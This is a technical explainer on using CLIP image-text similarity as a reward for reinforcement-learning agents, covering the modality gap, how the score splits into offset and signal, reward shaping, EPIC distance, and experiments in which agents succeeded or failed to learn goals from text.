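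Much of the disagreement arises because researchers studied different questions. Yi and colleagues describe the minimum of the loss when each image embedding could in principle coincide with its text embedding. Chowers and colleagues describe where training converges, which may be elsewhere because a solution with a gap can have almost the same loss. *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, a 2026 analysis of two-encoder training, reports a compatible result, that a gap can persist even when matching pairs align strongly. Contradictory data can also move the minimum itself. Schrodi and colleagues searched for the arrangement of two images and two texts on a circle with the lowest loss when some pairs were deliberately swapped. The best arrangement placed each image 84 degrees from its usual partner, which puts the average image and the average text 1.19 apart.

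How much the embeddings' starting positions affect the gap remains unsettled. When Schrodi and colleagues optimised 1,000 random pairs directly, without encoders, the gap nearly closed, but those embeddings started spread over the whole sphere. In simulations by Chowers and colleagues, embeddings that started in two tight clusters kept their gap. The digit models with complete captions started with a large gap that closed during training, so separate starting cones do not always leave a lasting gap, though they make it easier for one to persist.

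### How much of the narrow band comes from temperature

The temperature sets how far apart the scores have to be. The table shows the weight the correct text gets when it leads a single wrong text by 0.05. It also shows the lead the correct text needs to get 99 per cent of the weight against 32,767 equally similar wrong texts, the number in CLIP's training task.

| τ | Weight from a lead of 0.05 | Lead needed for a 99 per cent share |
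|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 148 times | 0.15 |
| 0.07 | 2.0 times | 1.05 |
| 0.1 | 1.65 times | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.05 times | 15 (impossible) |

At CLIP's initial temperature of 0.07, even a perfect match with a similarity of 1 would not have a large enough lead unless the wrong texts scored below 0. At 0.01, the matching text's typical lead of about 0.15 is just enough. Real wrong texts are not all equally similar to the image, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the estimate is about the right size.

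The gap narrows the band of scores much less than low temperature and incomplete captions do. In the model by Yaras and colleagues, the length of the gap is at least 2γ, so a gap of 0.82 means γ is at most 0.41. The gap therefore lowers each score by at most 0.17 and shrinks the differences between scores by at most 17 per cent. If matching pairs could otherwise reach 1 and random pairs averaged 0, the gap would still leave a difference of at least 0.83, more than five times the difference in CLIP. With a low temperature, CLIP's much smaller difference is enough, and incomplete captions prevent many pairs from getting closer.

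Temperature is not an independent cause of the gap, since CLIP learned its own value from the same data. Raising it by hand can shrink the gap, but it can also make retrieval worse. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO while raising τ from 0.01 to 0.70, the gap fell to 0.02, compared with 0.88 with a learned temperature. Recall@1 for text-to-image search was 47.9 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent for the low-temperature model.

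## Which part of the gap harms a text-goal reward, and which part is harmless?

Simple algebra splits a CLIP score into a constant that every frame shares and an amount that changes as the agent acts. Only the changing amount can affect which state scores highest. Most of the modality gap is in the constant.

### The parts of a score

Let m_I be the average embedding of the frames in the agent's environment, and m_T the average embedding of a set of goal sentences. Each embedding is its average plus a deviation, so a frame is x = m_I + x' and a goal is g = m_T + g'. Multiplying out gives four terms:

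x·g = m_I·m_T + m_I·g' + x'·m_T + x'·g'

The terms m_I·m_T and m_I·g' do not contain x', so for a single goal they add up to a constant, the offset. The goal-independent term, x'·m_T, changes from frame to frame but does not contain g', so for a given frame it is the same whatever the goal sentence. Only x'·g' depends on both the frame and the particular goal, so the information about how well they match has to come from this term.

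The invented numbers below show what each part does when the goal is "a humanoid robot kneeling".

| Frame | Offset | Goal-independent term | Signal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling, in full view | 0.220 | +0.012 | +0.010 | 0.242 |
| Standing, in full view | 0.220 | +0.012 | −0.005 | 0.227 |
| Kneeling, half hidden | 0.220 | −0.015 | +0.010 | 0.215 |

The offset is the largest part of every score and has no effect on the ranking. The goal-independent term is much smaller, but it ranks a standing robot above a kneeling one.

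The gap contributes an offset to the scores because it displaces one cloud of embeddings relative to the other. Moving every image embedding by the same vector v adds v·g to every score, which is constant for a fixed goal embedding g. The displacement also changes the scale of the scores by slightly shrinking the differences between them.

The goal-independent term comes from the text cone. Its size depends on m_T, which is long because the text embeddings point in roughly the same direction. If the image and text cones coincided, m_T would equal m_I and the term would become x'·m_I, which still varies from frame to frame. A model with no gap could therefore rank states just as badly.

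The goal-independent term in the reward depends on which sentences go into m_T. With a broad mix of captions, it measures how much a picture resembles captions in general. With sentences about one robot, it also measures how clearly the picture shows a humanoid robot. If every sentence describes a pose on the floor, it also measures whether the robot is on the floor, even though getting there is most of the task for a robot that starts upright. The term biases the reward, which does harm when the bias favours states the goal does not call for.

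Only the half of CLIP's loss that compares images for one text limits the goal-independent term, because the term cancels in the half that compares texts for one image. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2023) found the same asymmetry by simplifying the loss in *Test-Time Distribution Normalization for Contrastively Learned Vision-language Models*. Replacing the competing texts with their average, m_T, gives the score x·(g − m_T), which has no goal-independent term. Replacing the competing images with their average, m_I, gives (x − m_I)·g, which keeps all of it. Their combined score, (x − m_I/2)·(g − m_T/2), keeps half. It raised Recall@1 on COCO and Flickr30K by an average of only 1.1 per cent across three models and both search directions, which suggests that the term does little harm when the pictures vary widely.

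Two other studies found that the shared part of the text embeddings can matter more. *When Text and Images Don't Mix* (2024) traces errors in anomaly detection, which flags unusual images by their scores, to the tight clustering of CLIP's text embeddings. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four-term expansion to search a collection for images of a concept, such as a dog. It subtracts the average text embedding from the concept's embedding, which removes both terms that contain m_T. This leaves only the signal and m_I·g', which is the same for every image.

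Tokas and colleagues tested the subtraction with four encoders as part of a method that estimates how much a classifier relies on a concept. On COCO-Stuff, a set of everyday scenes, subtraction alone improved the estimates for all four. With CLIP, the rank correlation between the estimates and the reference values rose from 0.27 to 0.33. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, CLIP did best without the subtraction. The faces are closer than the everyday scenes to an agent's near-identical frames, but the average text came from a broad list of words, which may not capture what descriptions of faces have in common. The evidence is also indirect, because the test evaluated the final estimates, not the ranking of images.

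The band is also narrow because frames from one environment look alike. This makes x' short, which shrinks both the goal-independent term and the signal. If both shrink by the same factor, the order of the frames stays the same. The width of the band therefore doesn't show whether the frames are in the right order.

### When a constant or a factor changes nothing

An agent maximises its return, the sum of its rewards, so whether an offset or a small scale matters depends on how it changes the returns. If every episode lasts exactly T steps, adding a constant c to every reward raises every policy's undiscounted return by cT. In a task that never ends, with discount factor γ, it raises every return by c/(1 − γ). In both cases the best policy stays the best. Multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, which also leaves the order of the policies unchanged.

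Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved how far this freedom extends. Besides rescaling, a designer can safely add a reward of the following form for moving from state s to state s':

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Here Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. This is called potential-based reward shaping. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward can make the best policy worse in some environment. Adding a constant to the reward is a special case of shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state adds c to each reward.

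In the proof, each intermediate potential appears in the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. Over an infinite trajectory, the discounted last potential goes to 0, and the first does not depend on the agent's actions.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) use a bicycle example to show what happens without the cancellation. The rider loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so riding in circles for ever earns more than arriving. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the road, each step back takes away the 3 points that the step forward earned, so the rider gains nothing by circling. The problem occurred in a 1998 experiment,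 where a simulated cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

The goal-independent term affects the reward in the same way as the unsafe bonus. The agent receives x'·m_T at every step it spends in a state and doesn't lose it on leaving, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

A designer could get that protection by using the CLIP score as a potential, so that the agent earns only changes in the score. But shaping can only help an agent learn a task that another reward already defines, so the goal sentence alone would no longer be enough. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this kind of shaping for robot arms, with a potential learned from five demonstrations and a separate signal for success. They warn that, because the potentials cancel, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment earns almost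 the same as one that never picked it up, so they add milestone rewards to distinguish the two.

To preserve the best policy, a reward has to keep the relative sizes of the differences between states as well as their order. For example, an agent might be able to either stay in a middling state or alternate between a bad state and a good one. With rewards of 0.20, 0.21 and 0.30 for bad, middling and good, alternating earns 0.25 per step, so it is better than staying. With rewards of 0.20, 0.29 and 0.30, the order is the same, but staying is better. Zhou and colleagues treat two similarity measures as equivalent when they always produce the same order, which is right for retrieval but not sufficient for a reward.

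### Episodes that end early

The argument for ignoring the offset depends on every policy receiving it equally often. But when an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds, a successful agent receives the offset fewer times.

Suppose an episode lasts at most 100 steps, and the score is 0.25 at every ordinary step and 0.27 at the goal. An agent that reaches the goal at step 50 and ends the episode earns 49 × 0.25 + 0.27 = 12.52, while one that never reaches it earns 100 × 0.25 = 25. The reward ranks the states correctly, yet the best policy is to avoid the goal. Subtracting 0.26 from every reward makes reaching the goal better, with a total of −0.48 instead of −1.

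| Behaviour | Total from raw scores | Total after subtracting 0.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal at step 50, episode ends | 12.52 | −0.48 |
| Never reaches the goal | 25.00 | −1.00 |
| Reaches the goal at step 50 and stays there to step 100 | 26.02 | 0.02 |
| Falls over at step 1, episode ends | 0.25 | −0.01 |

If the episode always runs for 100 steps, the agent that stays at the goal earns 1.02 more total reward than the one that never gets there, with or without subtracting the offset. If success ends the episode, the offset determines which agent earns more.

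The last row shows the risk of subtracting a constant. If falling over also ends the episode, an agent with the shifted reward does best by falling immediately, because −0.01 is better than −0.48. To make finishing at step 50 better than both idling and falling, the constant would have to be within about 0.0004 of 0.25. The scores of real frames vary by far more than that, so one constant is unlikely to work in an environment where both success and failure end the episode.

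Researchers met this problem earlier in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent is rewarded for resembling an expert. According to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), rewards that are always positive encourage the agent to survive, and rewards that are always negative encourage it to end the episode. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) adds that when an episode can end in several ways, a heavy penalty per step can lead the agent to seek the quickest ending instead of completing the task. Raw CLIP scores are nearly always positive, so they encourage the agent to survive.

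De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, show how to shift rewards without changing the ranking of policies. They treat the end of an episode as entering a state with zero reward and staying there forever. The shift must also apply to the steps spent in that state, so subtracting b from every reward means subtracting a further b/(1 − γ) when the episode ends.

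For a text-goal reward, this correction would restore the wrong preference for never finishing. In the 100-step example, it would subtract 0.26 for each of the 50 steps that the successful agent skips. That agent's total would fall to −13.48, against −1.00 for never finishing, the same difference of 12.48 as with the raw scores. De Asis and colleagues designed the method for environments whose original reward already describes the task. With a CLIP score, the purpose of subtracting is to change the order of policies.

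An offset can also make a bad reward look good. In CartPole, a standard test, an agent balances a pole on a cart, and an episode normally ends when the pole tips too far. Any positive reward then teaches the agent to keep the pole up, so a CLIP reward would appear to work even with an irrelevant sentence. Rocamonde and colleagues removed the early ending for this reason and used episodes of 200 steps. Their humanoid episodes were fixed at 100 steps, so the offset could not change the best policy in either task.

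### When the size of the differences matters

**Entropy bonus.** Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm behind the humanoid results, adds a bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps the agent exploring. With entropy weight α, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected return after the action, including future bonuses. Suppose the agent has two actions, with rewards of 0.27 and 0.25 and no later consequences. At α = 0.1, the value Rocamonde and colleagues set for one of their simpler tasks, the agent picks the better action only 55 per cent of the time. If the rewards were 50 times larger, it would pick that action almost 100 per cent of the time.

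A small difference in reward has more effect when it lasts. If the better action lets the agent stay at the goal, and γ is 0.95, the advantage grows to 0.02/(1 − 0.95) = 0.4 and the probability of choosing that action rises to 98 per cent. Some versions of the algorithm adjust α during training to hold the randomness at a set level, which largely compensates for a small reward scale. Compression is therefore most likely to hurt when α is fixed and a good action's benefit is brief.

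Designers often add a text-goal reward to an ordinary task reward. Suppose a robot receives a speed reward between 0 and 1 per step, plus a CLIP score that is 0.02 higher in the right pose. If the pose lowers the speed reward by 0.03, the agent will ignore the text goal. Multiplying the CLIP score by 50 raises the pose's advantage to 1 point, but if the goal-independent term varies by 0.03, that variation grows to 1.5 points.

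Developers of image generators have the same difficulty when they train on several rewards, often including CLIPScore, a CLIP-based measure of how well a picture matches its prompt. In *ReCAST*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) criticise fixed reward weights because rewards become informative at different stages of generating an image. They also describe GDPO, an earlier method that puts rewards on a common scale before adding them. This keeps a reward with a narrow range from having too little effect on the sum, but it equalises the rewards' total variation, including variation unrelated to the goal.

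Noise that averages to zero in every state does not change the best policy, but it makes that policy harder to find. Suppose the scores of two states differ by 0.02 on average, and each frame adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Averaging 8 frames from each state brings the standard error of the difference down to 0.01, half the difference itself. If the difference is only 0.002 with the same noise, reaching that ratio takes 800 frames from each state. Multiplying the scores by 50 does not reduce the number of frames needed, because it also multiplies the noise by 50.

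Much of the apparent noise in CLIP scores comes from changes in the picture that are irrelevant to the goal, such as the angle of an arm or the amount of floor in view. The same frame always gets the same score, so an agent that can control those details can learn to exploit them. Xu and colleagues warn that the scores of general vision-language models are inconsistent from one moment to the next, and that small inconsistencies can misdirect exploration.

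The offset can also slow learning, even when it cannot change the best policy. An agent that learns values (expected returns) has to learn the constant as well as the differences. With γ = 0.99, staying in ordinary states forever is worth 25 and staying at the goal is worth 27, so most of what the network must represent is the same in every state. De Asis and colleagues found that subtracting a learned average from the rewards, with their correction for episode endings, could reduce how much experience an agent needs.

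Some designers count a goal as reached when its score passes a threshold. Using the same threshold for every goal can fail because the offset contains m_I·g', which differs from goal to goal. Suppose "kneeling" scores 0.22 in ordinary frames and 0.24 at the goal, while "the lotus position" scores 0.26 and 0.28. With a threshold of 0.25, kneeling never counts as reached and the lotus position always does, although CLIP ranks the frames correctly for both.

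Tokas and colleagues set a separate threshold for each concept when they look for the parts of an image that show it. The threshold is the concept's average similarity plus 1.5 standard deviations, which removes both the offset and the scale. About 7 per cent of the image patches pass. A rule like this has a weakness as a success signal, because some frames will usually pass even if the agent has never come near the goal.

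### Measuring distortion with EPIC distance

A measure that ignores offset and scale lets researchers check the rest of the reward separately. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to compare two reward functions without training an agent on either.

EPIC first removes any potential-based shaping. Let M(s) be the average reward for a step out of state s when the action and the next state are random, and let M_avg be the average of M over random states. For a transition from s to s' under action a, the adjusted reward is:

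R(s, a, s') + γM(s') − M(s) − γM_avg

EPIC then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 when one adjusted reward is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

For a text-goal reward, the first step is simple. The score depends only on the state the agent reaches, and Rocamonde and colleagues show that the adjustment then just subtracts the average reward, which does not affect the correlation. They compare the CLIP score with human labels of 1 for frames that show the goal and 0 for the others. If p is the share of goal frames and σ the standard deviation of all the scores, then:

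ρ = √(p(1 − p)) × (average score of goal frames − average score of other frames) / σ

The table applies the formula to invented scores. Goal frames make up half the set, and the spread is the standard deviation within each group.

| Reward | Goal frames | Other frames | Spread | ρ | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Narrow band, no irrelevant variation | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
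| Narrow band, some irrelevant variation | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| The same scores multiplied by ten | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Narrow band, more irrelevant variation | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

The EPIC distance stays at 0 when a perfect reward is compressed into a band 0.02 wide, but it rises when the reward varies for reasons unrelated to the goal. It therefore detects the goal-independent term and errors in the signal, but not the offset or the compression. So an agent with a fixed entropy weight, or with a second reward, may fail to learn the task even when the distance is low.

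It also doesn't cover episodes that end on success. The raw and shifted rewards in the 100-step example are at distance 0, yet idling earns more than finishing under one and less under the other. Gleave and colleagues derive their results for discounted tasks that never end, where adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the best policy.

They also prove a bound on regret, the return an agent loses by optimising reward B when the true reward is A:

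regret ≤ 16 K ‖R_A‖ D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R_A‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward. K is at least 1, and it grows when the best policies visit transitions that are rare in the comparison set. The bound is too loose to be useful at the distances in the table. With labels of 0 and 1, no agent can lose more than 1/(1 − γ), but the bound exceeds that limit once D passes about 0.09 if half the frames show the goal. *STARC* (2023) also proves that no metric of EPIC's type is sound, meaning none guarantees a small loss relative to the range of returns possible in the environment.

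EPIC distances predicted training results in experiments. In a maze task, Gleave and colleagues compared learned rewards with the true one, using transitions from an agent that moved at random. Agents trained on two rewards at distances of 0.04 and 0.07 had returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Agents trained on two others, at 0.57 and 0.78, had returns of −27 and −31.

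The measured distance between two rewards depends on which transitions are used to compare them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward, Mirage, that matched the true one except near a single rarely visited state, a false goal where it gave more reward than at the real goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.02 on a random agent's transitions and almost 0 on an expert's, but an agent trained on it found the false goal and scored −30. On a mixture of random and expert transitions, the distance rose to 0.40.

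A CLIP reward is open to the same failure, because training pushes an agent toward whichever frames score highest, including unlabelled ones. For the humanoid, Rocamonde and colleagues compared CLIP models of several sizes on labelled frames from successive stages of a single training run, which used their largest model. An agent trained with a smaller model may find high-scoring poses that are missing from this set, and the measured distance would not reflect them.

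## Do agents trained on raw CLIP scores learn the task?

Agents can learn some tasks from raw CLIP scores despite the modality gap. In 2023, a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses this way. In longer and visually stranger tasks, agents with similarity rewards have done worse than agents without them. The evidence suggests that these failures happen mostly because encoders miss relevant details and simulators look unlike CLIP's training images, and that the gap contributes much less.

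### Five poses out of eight

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid for 10 million steps per pose, with r(s) = x(s) · g as the only reward. For each pose, they ran four random seeds and kept the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward. One author watched 100 episodes from that checkpoint and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of the episode's 100 steps.

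| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling | 100% |
| Lotus position | 100% |
| Standing up | 100% |
| Arms raised | 100% |
| Doing the splits | 100% |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |

The rates come from the best run, so they don't show how often training succeeds. But a user without labels could also pick that run, because doing so requires only the CLIP score. The only rater was not independent, although it is easy to tell whether a robot is doing the splits.

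These runs used the raw score, without rescaling it or comparing it with a baseline prompt. The rewards therefore kept both the narrow band and the offset, which is harmless when episodes have a fixed length, and agents could still learn five poses.

Whether agents learned the task depended on the size of the CLIP model. Rocamonde and colleagues compared four models on kneeling, with two seeds each. The largest, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG-14, gave a success rate of 100 per cent, while the three smaller ones, RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, all gave 0. On labelled frames, by contrast, each increase in size moved the scores of kneeling and other frames further apart and reduced the EPIC distance to human labels. An agent apparently needs the separation to pass some level before it learns the pose, and the results on labelled frames did not show where that level was.

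A shrinking gap probably doesn't explain the improvement. Rocamonde and colleagues did not measure the gap, but Dhimoïla and colleagues found that the larger OpenCLIP model had a wider gap than the smaller one on all three datasets. The simpler explanation is that the larger encoder distinguishes kneeling from similar poses more reliably.

The three failed poses can also be explained without the gap. The humanoid has round feet, so standing on one leg may be impossible in the simulator. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not see the difference. The goal sentences may have added to the problem. "A humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" mostly describes a standing robot, so an agent could probably earn most of the available reward by standing. More work on the wording and training settings brought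 no major improvement. These explanations remain conjectures because the paper does not report how CLIP scored a robot already placed in the right pose. Without those scores, it is hard to tell whether the reward failed to recognise crossed arms or the agent never happened to cross them.

### Simulators that look wrong

The humanoid results also depended on how the simulator drew the scene. With the original colours and camera, the success rate for kneeling was 36 per cent. More realistic colours for the robot and background raised it to 91 per cent, and also fixing the camera in place, angled slightly down at the robot, raised it to 100 per cent.

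MountainCar, a standard test in which a car has to reach the top of a hill, gave a similar result. The default version draws the hill as a bare line. Its CLIP reward peaked at roughly the right place but was poorly shaped on the way there, and no agent learned the task. After Rocamonde and colleagues added textures to make the scene resemble a car on a mountain, agents trained with their baseline-prompt method succeeded every time at most settings.

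The colour change is informative because the encoder, the sentence and the task stayed the same. The new colours may have altered the measured gap by moving the average frame embedding m_I, but a shift shared by all frames only adds a constant to the reward. To raise 36 per cent to 91, the new colours must have changed how frames differ from one another, for instance by making a bent knee affect the embedding more. An encoder that has seen few pictures like the simulator's may still be able to recognise the pose once the picture looks familiar.

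Later researchers have made similar changes. In *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning*, Luo, He and colleagues (2024) placed their simulated humanoid and dog on green grass under a blue sky before training them on sentences.

### A picture instead of a sentence

One way to measure the harm from comparing across modalities is to keep CLIP's image encoder but replace the goal sentence with a goal image. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) did this in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, using a simulated kitchen where a robot arm turned knobs and opened doors and a microwave. They ranked frames from successful and failed attempts by similarity to the goal and measured what share of the top 25 showed the goal achieved. The table gives CLIP's averages over six goals for the main test and a harder version.

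| Goal given as | Main test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from the same kitchen | 90.8% | 77.3% |
| Photo from the internet | 60.7% | 37.0% |
| Drawing | 41.9% | 16.7% |
| Sentence | 9.8% | 0% |

In the main test, ranking frames by their similarity to a sentence was no better than picking them at random, given that 11.4 per cent of all frames showed the goal achieved. The result varied by task, with a rate of 46 per cent for one door and zero for the two knobs.

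The offset cannot explain this, since it leaves the order of the frames unchanged. Cui and colleagues also found that subtracting the starting point from each embedding worked best. They compared the change in the robot's camera image since the start with the change from a starting picture to a goal picture:

similarity = cos(x_t − x_0, g_goal − g_start)

Any vector shared by all image embeddings cancels in x_t − x_0, and the same holds for the goals. The paper doesn't state outright whether this version was also used for the sentences. If it was, the sentences failed even after the subtraction had removed the displacement between the image and text embeddings.

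The remaining explanation is the direction in which the image embedding changes. Opening the microwave moves the image embedding, and the score rises only if that movement points partly in the direction of the sentence's embedding. A picture from the same kitchen shares the camera angle, furniture and robot with the agent's frames, so it can match them on details that no caption would mention. Internet photos share none of these and still did far better than sentences, even though CLIP's loss never compares two images. This suggests that the image embeddings contained information about the goal that the sentences failed to pick out, a cross-modal problem separate from the distance between image and text embeddings.

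In two further versions of the test, CLIP did badly even with pictures from the same kitchen, finding 17.5 and 15.1 per cent, compared with 10.8 and 6.0 for sentences. The problem can also lie in CLIP's image embeddings. On real videos of people opening things such as drawers, fridges and laptops, with frames from other videos as goals, CLIP found 47 per cent. ResNet-50 and MoCo, two image encoders trained on a much smaller collection without any text, each found about 90 per cent. The modality gap could not have affected this comparison, which involved no sentences.

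Cui and colleagues trained agents only with internet photos as goals. Using the similarity as the reward on a fixed set of recorded attempts, their agent earned 90.8 per cent of an expert's return, compared with 80.7 per cent for an agent that imitated the recordings. Because they trained no matching agent on sentences, the ranking test shows how poor a reward the sentences would have given, but not how well an agent trained on it would have performed.

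### What makes the robot matrix weak

The weak diagonal in *MARVL*'s table of robot images and instructions is ambiguous in the same way. The matching signal may be small, or some rows and columns may have much higher scores than others. In the four-term expansion of the score, m_I·g' raises or lowers a whole column and x'·m_T a whole row, so only x'·g' can make an image match its own instruction. Subtracting the row and column averages would separate the two explanations, but the published matrix shows the similarities before any such subtraction.

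The fine-tuned version shows a row effect, with images from the pushing task scoring low against all five instructions. *MARVL* attributes this to the scene, which contains little besides the robot arm, so CLIP has few objects to connect with any words. If the amount in view changed as the robot moved, the same effect would raise and lower the reward regardless of the instruction.

The researchers trace much of the problem to the camera's viewpoint. They plotted embeddings of images from five tasks and three viewpoints, and the points grouped by viewpoint rather than task. When they switched cameras at random every five steps during a successful run, the raw score jumped with the changes of view. With a single fixed camera, the viewpoint contributes the same amount to each frame's score and does no direct harm. The raw score also rose and fell erratically along successful runs and often dropped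 as the robot approached the goal. This second problem matters more for a text-goal reward because it puts states in the wrong order.

*MARVL* then fine-tuned the image encoder on 500 simulator images that showed each scene from several viewpoints. Afterwards, the embeddings grouped by task and the diagonal became much stronger. This is good evidence that a model can learn from very little data to tell the five tasks apart, but weaker evidence that viewpoint caused the original confusion, because one part of the fine-tuning loss directly rewards matching each image to its own instruction.

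The team also trained agents using the untuned encoder with the rest of their method, and these learned less well. The drop was severe on a simulated robot that the fine-tuning had not covered. Both versions of the method had a gap between images and text, and *MARVL* doesn't report whether fine-tuning changed its size. The encoder was OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, a much smaller model than the one used to train the humanoid to kneel, so some of the failures might not occur with a larger model.

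### Worse than no similarity reward

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024, since revised) reports that agents did worse with a similarity reward than without it. The researchers chose long tasks. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player has to fetch keys and avoid falls, Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game, and the Minigrid task has the agent visit objects in a maze in a set order. In each, the agent received a list of instructions and a reward for matching the current instruction, added to the game's own rare rewards.

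The Pixl2R reward model compared the instruction with the latest frame, while ELLM- compared it with the changes over several frames. The baseline was an agent with DEIR, an exploration bonus that rewards seeing something new and uses no language. Scores combine the agent's success rates on the separate steps of each task.

| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
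| Exploration bonus (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Both similarity rewards scored below the exploration bonus everywhere. They also scored below having no added reward, though in Montezuma the difference was tiny.

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned these CLIP encoders because the games look cartoonish or abstract. They used about 80,000 pairs of instructions and short clips for Minigrid and Crafter, and about 300 for Montezuma. The results are therefore weak evidence of how unmodified CLIP would do, but they show that adapting the encoder to the game is not enough. On held-out expert data from Crafter, 98 per cent of the matches that the latest-frame model accepted were correct, yet the Crafter agent trained with that model's reward did much worse than one trained without it. Expert recordings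 contain few of the odd situations that a learning agent gets into, and the reward has to be right in those too.

The Crafter result may have another cause. Huang and colleagues gave the agent a fixed list of instructions leading to a diamond and found that the list itself hindered the agent, because it had no instructions for handling a zombie attack.

### False positives and false negatives

Huang and colleagues blame false positives, which are rewards for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction. A false negative is a missing reward for behaviour that does. They reason that a false negative leaves the agent where it would have been without the reward, while a false positive gives it the wrong behaviour to pursue.

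They first checked whether their reward models could detect mismatches between clips and instructions. They played clips backwards, negated instructions ("do not" climb the ladder), swapped the order of two steps, and cut off half of a two-step clip. The altered pairs still got high scores. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards over large areas of the map, including for falling off cliffs.

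To separate false positives from a learned model's other faults, they replaced the model in Montezuma with hand-built rewards computed from the agent's position in the game. The agents also received RND, a novelty bonus. The table shows how often each agent reached the exit over five runs and a measure of learning speed (higher is better).

| Reward added to the novelty bonus | Reached the exit | Learning speed |
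|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.550 |
| Accurate reward for each instruction | 100% | 0.608 |
| Small extra rewards near each target | 73.3% | 0.183 |
| Rewards for later instructions before earlier ones | 16.7% | 0.051 |

The agent without an instruction reward can be seen as having only false negatives, and it did far better than either agent with false positives. In the last case, the agent tried to follow the final instruction, "walk left to the door", without fetching the key first. In another test, the researchers either removed a share of the correct rewards or added rewards of 0.1 in the same share of irrelevant states. The added rewards hurt performance more, although each was a tenth as large as a correct reward.

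They support the hypothesis with a theorem that treats the reward as an estimate of a state's future value. An existing result limits how much bias such estimates can add to what the agent learns, provided they are never too high. The limit no longer holds if some are too high, because the agent may be drawn to overrated states and so visit them more often. This doesn't prove that the agent will learn worse, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

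These false positives can all occur without a modality gap. A model that gives a reversed clip the same score as the original has failed to represent frame order, and one that ignores "do not" has failed to represent negation. Moving the image embeddings closer to the text embeddings would not fix either failure.

The offset could have done harm through the reward cap that Huang and colleagues took from earlier work. The agent can earn at most 2.0 in total for each instruction, and it moves on to the next instruction once it reaches that amount. If every frame scored at least 0.25, as ordinary frames can with unmodified CLIP, the agent would reach the cap within eight steps whatever it did, and the system would treat the instruction as complete. Fine-tuning probably changed the level of the scores, and requiring a minimum score for reward, as earlier methods did, would reduce the problem.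 Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a high total reward does not mean the agent has carried out the instruction, but they did not measure how much of the total came from the offset.

### BiMI, a reward that pays once

BiMI (Binary Mutual Information), the reward that Huang and colleagues propose, accepts more false negatives in exchange for fewer false positives. For a stretch of behaviour h and an instruction l, it pays:

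r = max(1[c(h, l) ≥ q] − p(l), 0)

Here c is the similarity score, and the bracket is 1 if the score reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise. The agent receives this reward once and then moves on to the next instruction. The threshold is calculated from known correct pairs and is meant to accept at least 90 per cent of them. The last term, p(l), is the instruction's share of all detections in the previous round of training. It lowers the reward for frequently detected instructions, because a signal that fires constantly is probably wrong. If "climb the ladder" accounted for 60 per cent of detections, its reward would be 0.4, while the reward for an instruction with 5 per cent would be 0.95.

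The threshold controls how many correct matches are accepted but does not control how many wrong ones are. In the held-out Minigrid data, about 30 per cent of the matches the latest-frame model accepted were wrong.

With that model, BiMI raised the Minigrid score from 12.4 to 37.5, and most of the gain came from the single yes-or-no reward. The Montezuma score rose slightly, from 0.142 to 0.162. The Crafter score fell from 9.4 to 8.0 because players have to eat and drink repeatedly, and the frequency term penalises those actions. Adding BiMI to the exploration bonus raised the score from 0.174 to 0.267 in Montezuma and only slightly, from 55.5 to 57.7, in Minigrid, but lowered it from 19.7 to 11.0 in Crafter.

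Giving the reward only once, when the score passes a threshold, stops small positive scores from adding up. It also removes the effect of a constant offset if the threshold is above that offset. The improvement in Minigrid could therefore mean that the offset did some harm, or that the harm came from wrong matches the agent could be rewarded for repeatedly. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

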